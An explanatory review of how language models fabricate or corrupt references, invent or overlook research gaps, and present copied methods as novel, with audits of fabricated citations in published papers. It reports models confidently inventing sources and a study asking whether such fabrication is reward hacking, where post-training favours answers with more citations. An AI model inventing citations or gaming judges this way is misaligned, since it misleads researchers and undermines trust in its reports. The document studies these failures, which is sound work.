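# Invented references and invented research gaps in literature analysis by language models

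## What can go wrong when a language model analyses a literature?

Literature analysis means finding the published studies that bear on a question, establishing what they found and judging what is still unknown. Researchers now use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for parts of this work. They ask a model to find papers, summarise a field, say whether a question is still open and propose a way of studying it. The answers read well, and many are sound. However, some cite works that do not exist, or cite a real paper for a claim it does not contain. Others report that nobody has studied a question when somebody has, or describe an unstudied question as largely settled.

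Many of these errors are called hallucinations, meaning fluent output that is false or that has no basis in the sources a user supplied or in the text the model learned from. Researchers do not always agree on what counts as one. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that receives a passage giving Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street and then answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone testing summaries would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but someone testing general knowledge would not. Liu and colleagues conclude that a claim is true or false only against some reference, which may be a document, a database or the world at large, and they add a third verdict, "unknown", for claims that the reference cannot settle. In literature analysis, a citation is judged against the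 paper it points to, while a claim about a research gap is judged against the whole published record.

### Memory and retrieval

A language model writes text one small piece at a time, by computing how likely each possible next piece is given the text so far, picking one, appending it and repeating. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, developers run enormous quantities of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers, or parameters, to improve its predictions. In post-training, they refine the result, for example by rewarding outputs that people prefer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the pretraining text isn't labelled as true or false. This is partly why models invent references.

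A model's parametric memory is what it can recall from its parameters alone, without looking anything up. It can be excellent for famous works and poor for obscure ones, and the prose sounds the same in both cases. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the paper behind OpenAI's post, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe asking three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Without searching the web, each chatbot gave a different plausible title and a year, and every title and year was wrong.

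Grounding means making a language model answer from retrieved documents instead of from parametric memory. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) built a system that does this in two parts. A retriever converts the question into a list of numbers, compares it with a list for each passage in an index (theirs covered Wikipedia) and selects the few closest passages. The language model then writes its answer from the question and those passages.

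Grounding a model in retrieved documents does not stop it from writing from memory. When the system that Lewis and colleagues built wrote out the titles of two Hemingway novels, the retrieved passages steered the first word of each title, but after that no passage mattered much more than another. The model could apparently finish the titles by itself, so the researchers tested this by giving the start of one title to a model without retrieval, which completed it. Something similar can happen with references. According to *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026), a model connected to a bibliographic database may still fabricate or corrupt the details of a reference while it processes the search results.

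Most people use a model inside a larger product that adds a chat window, web access and other software. Some of these products are agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser and with little human supervision. A deep research agent searches in many steps and writes a long report with citations. It can make every error below, and a reader has more pages to check.

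### A made-up request

The student, papers, authors and state of the field in this example are all made up. A doctoral student in ecology studies bumblebees that feed on road verges. She asks a language model whether traffic noise makes the bees visit fewer flowers, and whether colonies beside a busy road get used to the noise over a summer. She also asks which papers matter and what method she should try.

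Three publications in her imaginary field are relevant. Okafor and Lind played recorded traffic noise in an apple orchard and found that honeybees visited fewer blossoms. Brandt counted bumblebee visits to flowers beside a motorway, but published in an acoustics journal and used the terms "vibratory disturbance" and "foraging events", never "traffic noise". Tanaka, who was interested in wind turbines and hoverflies, buried loudspeakers in flower plots, alternated noisy and silent days, and counted the insects with cameras. Nobody has monitored a bumblebee colony through a noisy summer.

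Suppose a language model puts "Hartmann and Silva (2021), Road Noise Suppresses Foraging in Bumblebees" at the top of a reading list, but no such paper exists. This is a fabricated reference. Readers can't detect it from the wording alone, because the title resembles that of a real paper on the subject.

Okafor and Lind's orchard study also appears on the list, but with the wrong year and a digital object identifier (DOI, the permanent code that publishers attach to an article) that leads to an article about soil fungi. This is a corrupted reference, meaning a real work cited with wrong details. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, sort such errors field by field. A value may have no source, belong to a different real paper, or be only partly right, like an author list that stops too early. They also accept details from any genuine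 version of a work, since a preprint and the later journal article can differ in year and venue.

A corrupted reference does not prove that a model wrote it. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a re-audit of references in survey papers about AI, describes a survey that credited a *Nature* feature article to "Jo, A." The name resembles that of the feature's illustrator, Pawel Jońca, so the error probably came from software that collected the credits automatically.

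The model then writes that traffic noise reduces pollination across insect-pollinated crops, and cites Okafor and Lind, who counted honeybees on apple trees. Even if the reference is correct in every detail, this is an unsupported citation, meaning that the cited work is real but does not say what the text claims it says. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, compare the citing sentence with the passage in the cited work that should support it, and distinguish nine ways the two can fail to match. Some are obvious, such as a changed number or a reversed finding. Others take more careful reading to detect, such as the over-generalisation in the student's pollination example, or a source that supports half of a sentence but does not address the rest.

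The student had also asked how much bee visits fall for every ten decibels of noise on the verges of her county. Nobody has measured this, but the model answers that visits fall by about one in eight. A question is unanswerable if the available evidence cannot settle it or if it rests on a false premise. Liu and colleagues, in their work on defining hallucination, illustrate the false premise with a question about the capital of Freedonia. The retrieved document states that Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film, but the sample answer still names a capital.

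The model should abstain from such a question, either by declining to answer or by saying that the evidence is insufficient. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) separate questions that nobody can answer from questions whose answers are merely unavailable to the model, for instance because the event happened after its training or because a supplied document omits the figure. The two are easy to confuse. A search may find a recent fact that the model lacks, but it won't find the student's decibel figure until somebody measures it.

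### Two opposite errors about gaps

The student's main concern was whether anyone had already done the work. "Research gap" is a loose term. Nyanchoka, Tudur-Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Key stakeholders' perspectives and experiences with defining, identifying and displaying gaps*, cite an earlier review that found twelve definitions. They start from one that defines a gap as a topic where missing or insufficient information limits the ability to reach a conclusion. Authors state some gaps directly, by writing that something remains unknown. Readers have to infer others from context. Salem (2025), in *GAPMAP*, calls these implicit and tests models on both kinds.

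The model replies that no published study has measured the effect of traffic noise on bumblebee visits, but Brandt has measured it. Brandt's article is the answering paper, a published work that already answers the research question. A gap reported when an answering paper exists is an invented gap. Differences in vocabulary probably caused the error, since a search for "traffic noise" would miss an article about "vibratory disturbance". This problem is common enough in real fields. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) gives the example of drug development, where laboratory scientists may describe a mechanism in biochemical terms while trial reports describe it through its clinical results.

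An overlooked gap is an open question that a model presents as wholly or partly studied. For example, nobody has studied whether colonies get used to the noise, but the model writes that existing work has "substantially addressed" the question and cites the orchard study.

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol was asked whether a research question had already been studied. The question was whether a language model can use a handful of a person's past decisions to predict which personal information they will share in a conversation. GPT-6-Sol answered that this had "substantially" been studied, though the exact setting might still be open. The paper it cited had tested other privacy settings and had used much more of each user's history. When Zyskind asked the same model for a separate yes-or-no judgement on the same evidence,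 it answered that the question was unstudied. The wording of a model's answer can therefore hide a research gap that the same model identifies correctly under a different prompt.

An invented gap could lead the student to spend a year repeating Brandt's measurements, while an overlooked gap could lead her to drop an open question she could have answered. Zyskind adds that a reviewer may undervalue a paper that answers such a question. A model that calls more questions open will tend to invent more gaps and overlook fewer, so a single accuracy score can hide an increase in one error behind a decrease in the other.

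Finally, the model proposes to bury loudspeakers in flower plots, alternate noisy and silent days and count visits by camera. It describes this method as novel, but the steps are the same as in Tanaka's experiment. Reusing a published method is common and acceptable, but the student would be claiming it as new and giving Tanaka no credit. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked experts to look for this kind of copying in research documents that models had generated. Their scale runs from a completely original proposal, through a mix-and-match of two or three earlier works, to a direct copy, in which the proposed method maps one-to-one onto methods in one or two earlier papers, even if the wording differs.

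### Why the errors need different checks

The errors in the student's answer can appear in the same paragraph and look equally convincing, but a person or program has to consult different sources to find each one.

| Error | What a checker has to consult |
|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | Library catalogues and publishers' databases |
| Corrupted reference | The publisher's record of the work, in each of its versions |
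| Unsupported citation | The text of the cited work |
| Answer to an unanswerable question | The available evidence, to see whether it contains an answer at all |
| Invented gap | The whole literature, in search of one answering paper |
| Overlooked gap | The papers that the model cites as covering the question, then the wider literature |
| Method that copies published work | Earlier methods, including those from other fields and under other names |

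References are the easiest items on the list to check. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that whether a DOI resolves to the correct paper, and whether an author list matches the published one, are yes-or-no questions. But a failed look-up is weaker evidence than a successful one. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* mentions real works whose identifiers never resolve because the digital library that displays the identifiers did not register them. A checker that treated every unresolved identifier as proof of invention would flag these genuine references as fabricated. This is a false alarm, as is rejecting a new idea as old. A look-up also can't show whether the orchard study supports the sentence about insect-pollinated crops, so somebody has to read the study.

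A claimed research gap means that no published paper has answered the question. One paper that answers it refutes the claim, but an unsuccessful search doesn't quite prove it. The strength of that evidence depends on search recall, the share of relevant existing papers that a search finds, which the person searching seldom knows. Human experts face the same difficulty. In *Publication Dynamics Where Evidence Is Missing*, Moreal, Magro and colleagues (2026) studied "empty reviews", systematic reviews that found no suitable study. They note that an empty review can result from a very specific question or strict inclusion criteria as well as a real absence of research. An overlooked gap, where the model wrongly treats the work as already done, is somewhat easier to catch because the model usually cites the papers it credits with the work. The student can read the orchard study and see that it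 didn't follow any colonies through a summer, but whether another paper did is again a question about the whole literature.

A similar problem arises with proposed methods. A novelty check decides whether a proposed idea has already been published, typically by searching a database and having a language model judge whether any result is too similar. It can wrongly pass old ideas as new. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025) cites an independent evaluation of AI Scientist, a system that automates research. The system had classed micro-batching, a well-established way of feeding training data to a model in small portions, as novel.

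The check can also raise false alarms, and making it stricter does not fix both faults. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, add that most papers, including highly original ones, are not new in every contribution, and they argue for judging each claim in a proposal separately. The student's project could well be mixed in this way, using Tanaka's loudspeakers and cameras to study an unanswered question about bumblebee colonies. A check that can only accept or reject the whole proposal would either miss the borrowed method or reject the open question along with it.

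## Why do language models invent references?

The non-existent paper by Hartmann and Silva had a believable title, believable authors and a year. A language model can produce such a reference even if every reference in its training text was correct. This is more likely when the real papers on a subject are little known, or when the request doesn't allow the answer "I don't know". Researchers have also begun to look inside models for activity that accompanies a wrong title or author.

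### How correct text leads to false statements

The 2025 paper from OpenAI shows why pretraining leads to false statements by comparing the task of generating a valid statement with the task of classifying a given statement as valid or as an error. In the classification task, called Is-It-Valid, half the statements come from the training text and half are errors picked at random. A language model can do both tasks because it assigns a probability to every possible statement. If there are E possible errors, the model can serve as a classifier that accepts each statement it gives a probability above 1/E and rejects the rest.

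The following inequality connects the two tasks:

error rate of the generated text ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements, which is usually tiny compared with E. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of the training text that the classifier would accept.

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake. If it accepts an error, the model assigns that error a probability above 1/E and will sometimes generate it. If it rejects a valid statement, the model assigns too little probability to something that occurs in the training text. In a well-calibrated model, the statements below the threshold still have about the right total probability, so the probability missing from the valid ones goes to others below the threshold, almost all of which are false. Pretraining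 keeps δ small because a model with a large δ could predict its training text better by scaling the probabilities of accepted statements up or down, and training would normally have made that change already.

The errors to expect are therefore the ones that are hard to classify. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) contrast learnable patterns such as grammar with one-off details such as birthdays. A reference contains both. A model constantly encounters the order of author, year, title and journal, but that pattern doesn't reveal who wrote an obscure paper about orchards, so an invented reference can have flawless formatting.

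For facts without a pattern, the 2025 paper puts a number on the expected errors. A question is a singleton if the training text answers it exactly once, not counting replies of "I don't know". The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and ln is the natural logarithm.

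Singletons, the papers mentioned only once in the training text, matter because they indicate how much that text leaves out. A model may still get many singletons right because it has memorised them. The theorem builds on Alan Turing's estimate that the share of observations that have occurred exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once should expect to see more new ones. Likewise, a text that mentions many papers only once probably leaves out many others. A calibrated model answers questions about the missing papers too, because it responds "I don't know" only about as often as such responses appear in its training text.

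Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a training text contains 100 million statements about who wrote a paper, and that 20 million of them concern papers it mentions only once. The singleton rate is then 0.2. If every question has 10,000 plausible answers, 9,999 of them wrong, the second term is 0.0002 and the third is about 0.015. A perfectly calibrated model would then name a false author at least 18.5% of the time. With only one million statements and the same singleton rate, the third term grows to about 0.118 and the minimum falls to roughly 8%. The researchers also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is barely above the singleton rate, at most about 20.1% in the first example, so the bound can't be raised by much. These rates are averages, weighted by how often each paper comes up. The errors fall mainly on papers missing from the training text, so a student who asks only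 about a small speciality should expect a higher rate.

The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, which is chosen at random, independently of all the others, and can be written in only one way. It also assumes error-free training text and questions that arrive in the same proportions as in training. According to *Innovation* (2026), an earlier version of the theory assumes that no reliable signal outside the observed text separates facts from falsehoods. References fit these assumptions imperfectly. Someone who has published on bumblebees is more likely than other people to have written another paper on them, so a paper's authorship is not quite random. A page number is closer to random. Real reference lists also contain mistakes, and errors in the training text would tend to push the rate up.

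*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the prediction in simulations by varying the share of facts that occurred once in the training data. Hallucinations rose approximately in proportion to that share. The paper also found that deliberately miscalibrating a model, by giving extra weight to 312 training examples (about 6% of the data), halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Because these experiments were interventions, they support a causal interpretation, but they used simulated facts rather than references.

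The title of Kalai and Vempala's earlier version, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), is easy to misread as a claim about all models. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated in the sense used here. The bound therefore applies to models that have only been pretrained. After post-training, the bound may no longer apply, and models often hallucinate less, although Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this by rewarding guesses.

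### Famous papers and obscure ones

If repetition in the training text reduces errors, a model should cite famous papers more accurately than obscure ones. Outsiders can seldom count how often a paper appears in a company's training data, so Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, used the paper's citation count as a stand-in. He asked GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, without access to search, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer-science topics. He checked all 100 references by hand in Google Scholar.

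The longer analysis in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found 15 references completely correct, 68 corrupted and 17 fabricated. For 81 references that matched a real paper, Niimi measured how closely the generated text resembled the genuine details, on a scale where values near 1 mean almost identical. Similarity rose with the logarithm of the citation count (correlation 0.75). It rose most steeply at around 90 citations, and beyond roughly 1,000 the scores clustered near 1. With perhaps a few dozen citations, a specialist article such as the student's orchard study would fall in the range where the model mostly pieces details together.

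Niimi calls recall beyond this second threshold nearly verbatim, but his examples of errors include much more famous papers. One is the paper on retrieval-augmented generation by Lewis and colleagues, which had over 12,000 citations. GPT-4.1 gave the correct title and first author but listed a 2023 journal volume instead of the 2020 conference. The threshold is better read as the point where good recall becomes common. It also comes from one model and one discipline, and Niimi placed it where the scores levelled off.

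Some parts of a reference also need more repetition than others before a model reproduces them correctly. In the 68 corrupted references, titles and first authors became steadily more accurate as citations increased, starting from fairly low counts. Co-authors and journal names were mostly wrong until about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers remained unreliable even for famous papers. Niimi attributes this to people mentioning titles and first authors in many kinds of text, whereas the other details rarely appear outside reference lists. The accuracy of the year was practically unrelated to citations. He suggests that the model estimates the year from the period when a topic was active, which would explain why a correct title can come with a wrong year.

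A paper's fame can cause a different kind of error. Ian Goodfellow and his co-authors published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020, both among the best-known papers in machine learning. GPT-4.1 invented a reference to a 2023 paper by almost the same authors, "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". The added words resemble those in the titles of surveys on the subject. Niimi calls this memory interference, in which records with similar titles and authors blend into one that matches none of them. He compares it with Hopfield networks, a mathematical model of memory that can settle on a mixture of several stored patterns, but says this is an analogy, not a demonstrated mechanism.

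Blending also occurs with lesser-known work. When Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for papers on a marketing technique called RFM analysis, it cited an article that does not exist. The author names, the journal and the first words of the title came from different real publications. A reader who recognises one of the names may assume the whole reference is real.

All of this evidence is correlational. Highly cited papers are also older on average, and they attract blog posts and lecture notes. Citation counts cannot separate these influences, and nobody in these studies added a paper to the training text to see whether recall improved. The pattern is consistent with the simulations, where researchers controlled repetition directly.

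### Inside the model

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, collected about 108,000 references from nine open models, which anyone can download and inspect. The models were small by current standards (8 to 32 billion parameters) and worked without search. For each of 50 computer-science topics, every model produced lists of 5, 10 and 15 references in eight citation styles. A program compared every reference with OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and another model with web access reviewed the doubtful cases. Two experts checked a sample of 200 labels and agreed with 93% of them.

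Every model got author names wrong more often than any other part of the reference. In lists of 15, the share of references with correct authors ranged from 3.4% to 13.3%, and even the best model got only 8% of references entirely right. This does not necessarily conflict with Niimi's finding that first authors are relatively easy to recall, because an author list also includes co-authors, whose names were hard for GPT-4.1 to recall too. Citation style made no measurable difference.

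Error rates were lower for the first two references in a list, jumped at the third, and then levelled off. Chen and colleagues infer that models use up their most reliable memories early. This is plausible if a model tends to list famous papers first, but the experiment did not separate the effect of a paper's position from the effect of its fame.

The researchers then tested whether the strongest of these models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, has an internal signal that a detail is wrong. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers at each of its layers. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers, here to tell whether one field of a reference, such as the title or the authors, is correct. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, probes scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on new topics when tested on the same field they were trained on. When tested on a different field,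 they scored between 0.46 and 0.59, so a probe trained to detect false titles was nearly useless for detecting false authors.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, found a similar limit in a smaller model, Tülu 3 8B. A probe that could distinguish true from false general statements did no better than chance on citations, while one trained on citations scored 0.886 on references from other questions. These models do not seem to have one general signal for "this is made up" that a developer could read out. However, the separation was less sharp when Chen and colleagues repeated their test on Mistral-Small-24B, where the probes transferred noticeably better between fields. Probes also show only that information is present in the model's activity, not that the model uses it or "knows" a reference is false.

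To test for causes, Chen and colleagues changed the activity of individual neurons, the small units whose outputs feed into the model's later calculations. For each field, they selected neurons whose activity consistently accompanied errors, between 30 and 224 out of about 1.8 million. They switched these neurons off or multiplied their activity by four, then had the model generate new references. For comparison, they switched off equal numbers of randomly chosen neurons.

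| Field | Unchanged model | Selected neurons off | Random neurons off | Selected neurons × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% correct | 82.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% | 27.7% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% | 38.1% |

Switching off the selected neurons improved titles and authors by about six percentage points each, barely changed DOIs, and made years and venues worse. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so each gain amounts to six or seven references. The selected neurons did better than random ones in four of the five fields, but the difference fell just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.062).

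Amplification had a larger and more consistent effect, reducing accuracy in all five fields. But the researchers did not amplify random neurons for comparison, so general damage to the model could account for part of the drop. Amplifying the title neurons also reduced author accuracy to zero, which supports that explanation. The experiment is evidence that the selected neurons influence errors in one model, but it is far from providing a method for removing fabricated references.

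Other work examines what determines whether a model answers or declines. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. Some components respond to names about which the model can recall facts, and others to unfamiliar names. Manipulating these components could make a model refuse questions about familiar entities, or invent details about unfamiliar ones when it would otherwise have refused. The researchers found the components in a model that had only been pretrained, but the same components controlled refusals in the chat version. This suggests that post-training repurposed an existing mechanism.

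This suggests how a model that normally declines could still invent a reference. If an unfamiliar name triggers a refusal and a familiar one suppresses it, a well-known ecologist's name may be enough for the model to answer, even if it cannot recall any of her papers. It would then supply a title that suits her field. The manipulation shows that recognition affects refusals, but it is an inference that this leads to invented references.

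### Requests that leave no room for "I don't know"

Both Niimi and Chen and colleagues told their models how many references to return and in what format. Niimi's prompt required five papers as structured data with no additional explanation. GPT-4.1 could leave an uncertain field blank, but the prompt gave it no option to say that it could recall only two suitable papers. Niimi notes that such instructions effectively prevent a model from answering "I don't know". His figures therefore come from a model that was required to complete a list, and they might differ in a freer conversation.

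*Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), a study of the open model GPT-OSS-20B, describes the same pressure in prompts that demand "exactly k" references. Depending on how strict the scoring is, a model may express uncertainty and give no citations, or produce the required number without real support. Longer lists are also less accurate. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the share of correct titles from Mistral-Small-24B fell from 52.7% in lists of five to 34.1% in lists of 15, partly because later entries are weaker and longer lists contain more of them.

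Other conditions in a prompt can have a similar effect. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) compared four models under five sets of instructions. Under some of them, the models returned 7.4 to 8.0 references per claim, compared with 5.0 for Claude Sonnet under the basic prompt, but a smaller share passed verification. The models kept adding references after they had run out of ones that a checker could confirm.

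Naboulsi provides the clearest evidence that the request itself matters. He kept each model fixed and changed only the prompt. He used 900 questions about American court cases, scientific papers and medical research. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned real but rarely cited ones, and a third had no correct citation. Twelve open models answered every question under four prompts: the question alone, the question with a request for at least two citations, the question with a statement that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, and the question with a request for a long answer but no mention of sources.

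After post-training, asking for citations raised the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation from 34% to 74%. When the prompt asked for a long answer instead, the share was 45%, so length alone cannot explain the increase. Part of the effect comes from the number of citations, since a model that cites more has more chances to invent one. When Naboulsi adjusted for this number, the effect shrank considerably but did not disappear.

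The same request had the opposite effect on the three models that had only been pretrained. Their rate fell from 9% to less than 1%. These models often ignored the instruction, so the drop was hardly a sign of caution. One of them included a citation in only about 5% of its answers across all the prompts. Naboulsi later added a fourth pretrained model, Qwen2.5-72B, which invented more references when he asked for citations, as the post-trained models did. He does not know why. The increase in post-trained models appeared in all three subject areas, but the finding concerns open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters and no access to search. His main experiments included no closed commercial models.

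Niimi reports that a later test of 1,000 references also found fabrication in the newer models GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026), which describes that test, compares the models with and without extended reasoning, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. It examines how a model resolves conflicts between the user's constraints and what it can recall. Without search, further reasoning does not give the model access to a record it never memorised.

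Post-training seems to make models more likely to supply references. When Naboulsi asked models about rarely cited works, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% at its final stage. Most of the increase came with supervised fine-tuning, the first stage, in which developers train the model on example answers. Chen and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between a pretrained model and its post-trained version. The two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues' prompt made both versions fill in a list of references, whereas Naboulsi also counted answers that cited nothing. Post-training may therefore affect how readily a model offers a reference more than how well it recalls one.

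Naboulsi investigated whether models invent references because of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while failing at what the measure was supposed to capture. People and programs that judge answers during training may prefer those with sources and not check whether the sources exist. He built a simple judge that used only surface features of the citations, and it chose the post-trained model's answer in 86% of pairs, mainly because that answer cited more. Contrary to his prediction, however, post-training did not increase fabrication most for real but obscure works. Models might also invent references because post-training teaches them to follow instructions, including instructions to cite. Naboulsi did not separate these explanations, which would require changing the reward during training and measuring whether fabrication changes with it.

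## How many invented references reach published papers?

A fabricated reference appears in print only if the authors, reviewers and editors all miss it, so journals publish far fewer invented references than models produce. Still, several large audits found that the number in print has risen steeply since 2023. Their estimates of the total differ by a factor of 20 or more, mainly because they count different things.

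### What models produce on request

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten commercial models for papers on about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The models worked without search. Naser looked up 69,557 references in three databases and scored each out of 100 for how well it matched a real record, with the title counting for 60 points. Naser classed references scoring below 80 as unconfirmed. Their share ranged from 11.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

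Many of the unconfirmed references were real. Over half of the unconfirmed references scored between 65 and 79, and when another model searched the web for 75 of these, it found 71. If everything in this band counts as real, the range falls to between 9.3% and 23.8%. Most of the others were distorted versions of real titles. Only 6% of the unconfirmed references, or about 2.5% of everything the models cited, resembled no indexed publication. Naser calls all unconfirmed references hallucinated, so the headline rates include corrupted and some correct references as well as fabricated ones.

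Every model did worse when asked for significant recent advances (2020 to 2025) than when asked for the most influential papers. Naser could not confirm 74.1% of the "recent" references and 55.0% of the "seminal" ones. Both figures are high compared with the models' overall rates, probably because those rates also include the easier task of choosing five papers from a supplied list. We would expect the gap between the two prompts if models recall rarely mentioned papers badly, since other texts have had less time to mention recent papers. The unconfirmed share also varied by subject, from 26.6% in AI to 50.1% in structural engineering.

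The post-trained models that Naboulsi tested often invented references without being asked for any. Naser concludes instead that models fabricate references only on request, because none cited anything in 3,030 answers to a control prompt, but that prompt included an instruction not to cite papers.

Newer models are not always better. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had an unconfirmed share of 45.3%, about four times that of the newer GPT-5-mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than the older Haiku 3.5 (48.8%). Naser left out the largest models and those specialised in reasoning, so these rates can't be applied to the best systems of late 2026. In November, the headline of *Weekend reads* (2026), a weekly list of links from Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn papers, was "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past", which is a hint of improvement but not a measurement.

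### References that nobody can trace

Fabricated references in published papers are hard to count because catalogues also lack many genuine works, such as articles in small non-English journals. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) overcame this problem in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, which examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. Three of these, arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, host preprints, which are papers that authors post before peer review. SSRN mainly covers the social sciences and law. The fourth, PubMed Central, is an archive of biomedical journal articles.

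The researchers' software searched for each title in an index built from two large catalogues and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed entries that were not academic works and repaired badly extracted titles, which reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. A search of Google Scholar found some of the rest.

Some of the references that remained were genuine, so Zhao and colleagues did not label any single one as fabricated. They measured the unmatched share before language models came into wide use, when it was fairly stable, and treated it as the normal level of obscure works and software errors. They then estimated the share of fabricated references as the excess over that level. In a hypothetical example, if 1.0% of references were unmatched every year until 2022 and 1.3% were unmatched in 2025, the estimate for 2025 would be 0.3%.

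This method assumes that the normal level would have stayed the same without language models. It might have risen anyway, for example if authors had started citing more works that catalogues index slowly. But the unmatched share rose sharply in all four collections, which cover different fields and supply their reference lists in different ways, so a coincidental rise is not very likely.

| Collection | Excess share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month | Rise in share of papers with up to 10% unmatched | Rise in share of papers with 50% or more unmatched |
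|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 | 3.6 points | 0.1 points |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 | 1.5 points | 0.2 points |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 | 7.4 points | 2.0 points |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 | 1.4 points | 0.02 points |

Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 fabricated references in the four collections for all of 2025. Their data ended in August, so they assumed the trend continued through December. They consider the estimate a lower bound because their software accepted any reference with a real title, even if the other details were wrong.

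Most of the increase came from papers with only a few untraceable references, as one would expect if authors take suggestions from a model and check some of them. These papers also tended to have less experienced authors. On arXiv, their last authors had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than the last authors of comparable papers, and small teams had higher rates of untraceable references than large ones. Real researchers named in fabricated references had 69% more publications than those named in comparable genuine references, so models may be crediting prolific scientists with work that nobody did.

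Moderators and reviewers remove only some of these references. arXiv's volunteer moderators screen submissions but do not systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found a much higher rate of fabricated references in 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected, reaching 2.2% by August 2025. But most submissions pass, and the researchers estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references sent to arXiv appear on the site.

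To examine journals, the researchers compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. This figure leaves out preprints that journals rejected, so it measures only how often authors and editors leave fabricated references in papers that get published. Journals may stop more fabricated references by rejecting papers. The head of Grounded AI, which sells reference-checking software to publishers, reports in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) that the software flags about ten times as many suspect references in submissions as in published papers.

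### Why the Lancet audit found far fewer

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published a much lower count in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They audited 2.5 million papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, covering January 2023 to mid-February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. Each reference carried an identifier, and software compared the reference with the record under that identifier. If the two did not match, the software applied several filters to reduce false alarms and then searched four databases. The researchers classified a reference as fabricated if none of the databases contained the work, and as a reference error if the work existed under another identifier.

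The Lancet study found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, spread across 2,810 papers. The share of papers affected rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026. Zhao and colleagues also found a rise, but their rate is much higher. They estimate that about one reference in 370 was fabricated in PubMed Central in August 2025, compared with about one in 24,000 overall in the Lancet study.

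The two estimates cover different periods, which explains part of the difference. The Lancet total spans more than three years, including 2023, when fabricated references were rare. For the last quarter of 2025 alone, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is roughly one in 7,700 references, still some 20 times lower than the other estimate.

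The identifiers probably explain much of the remaining difference between the two estimates. The audit included only references with a PubMed identifier, which excluded 23% of them (HealthDay, 2026). An invented paper has no PubMed record, so it could enter the audit only if a person or software had attached an identifier to it anyway. A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* suspects that publishers' software often does this through loose matching, and that the most blatant fakes are among the excluded references. The two estimates would agree if a little over 1% of the excluded references were fabricated, which is a lower rate than Zhao and colleagues found on SSRN.

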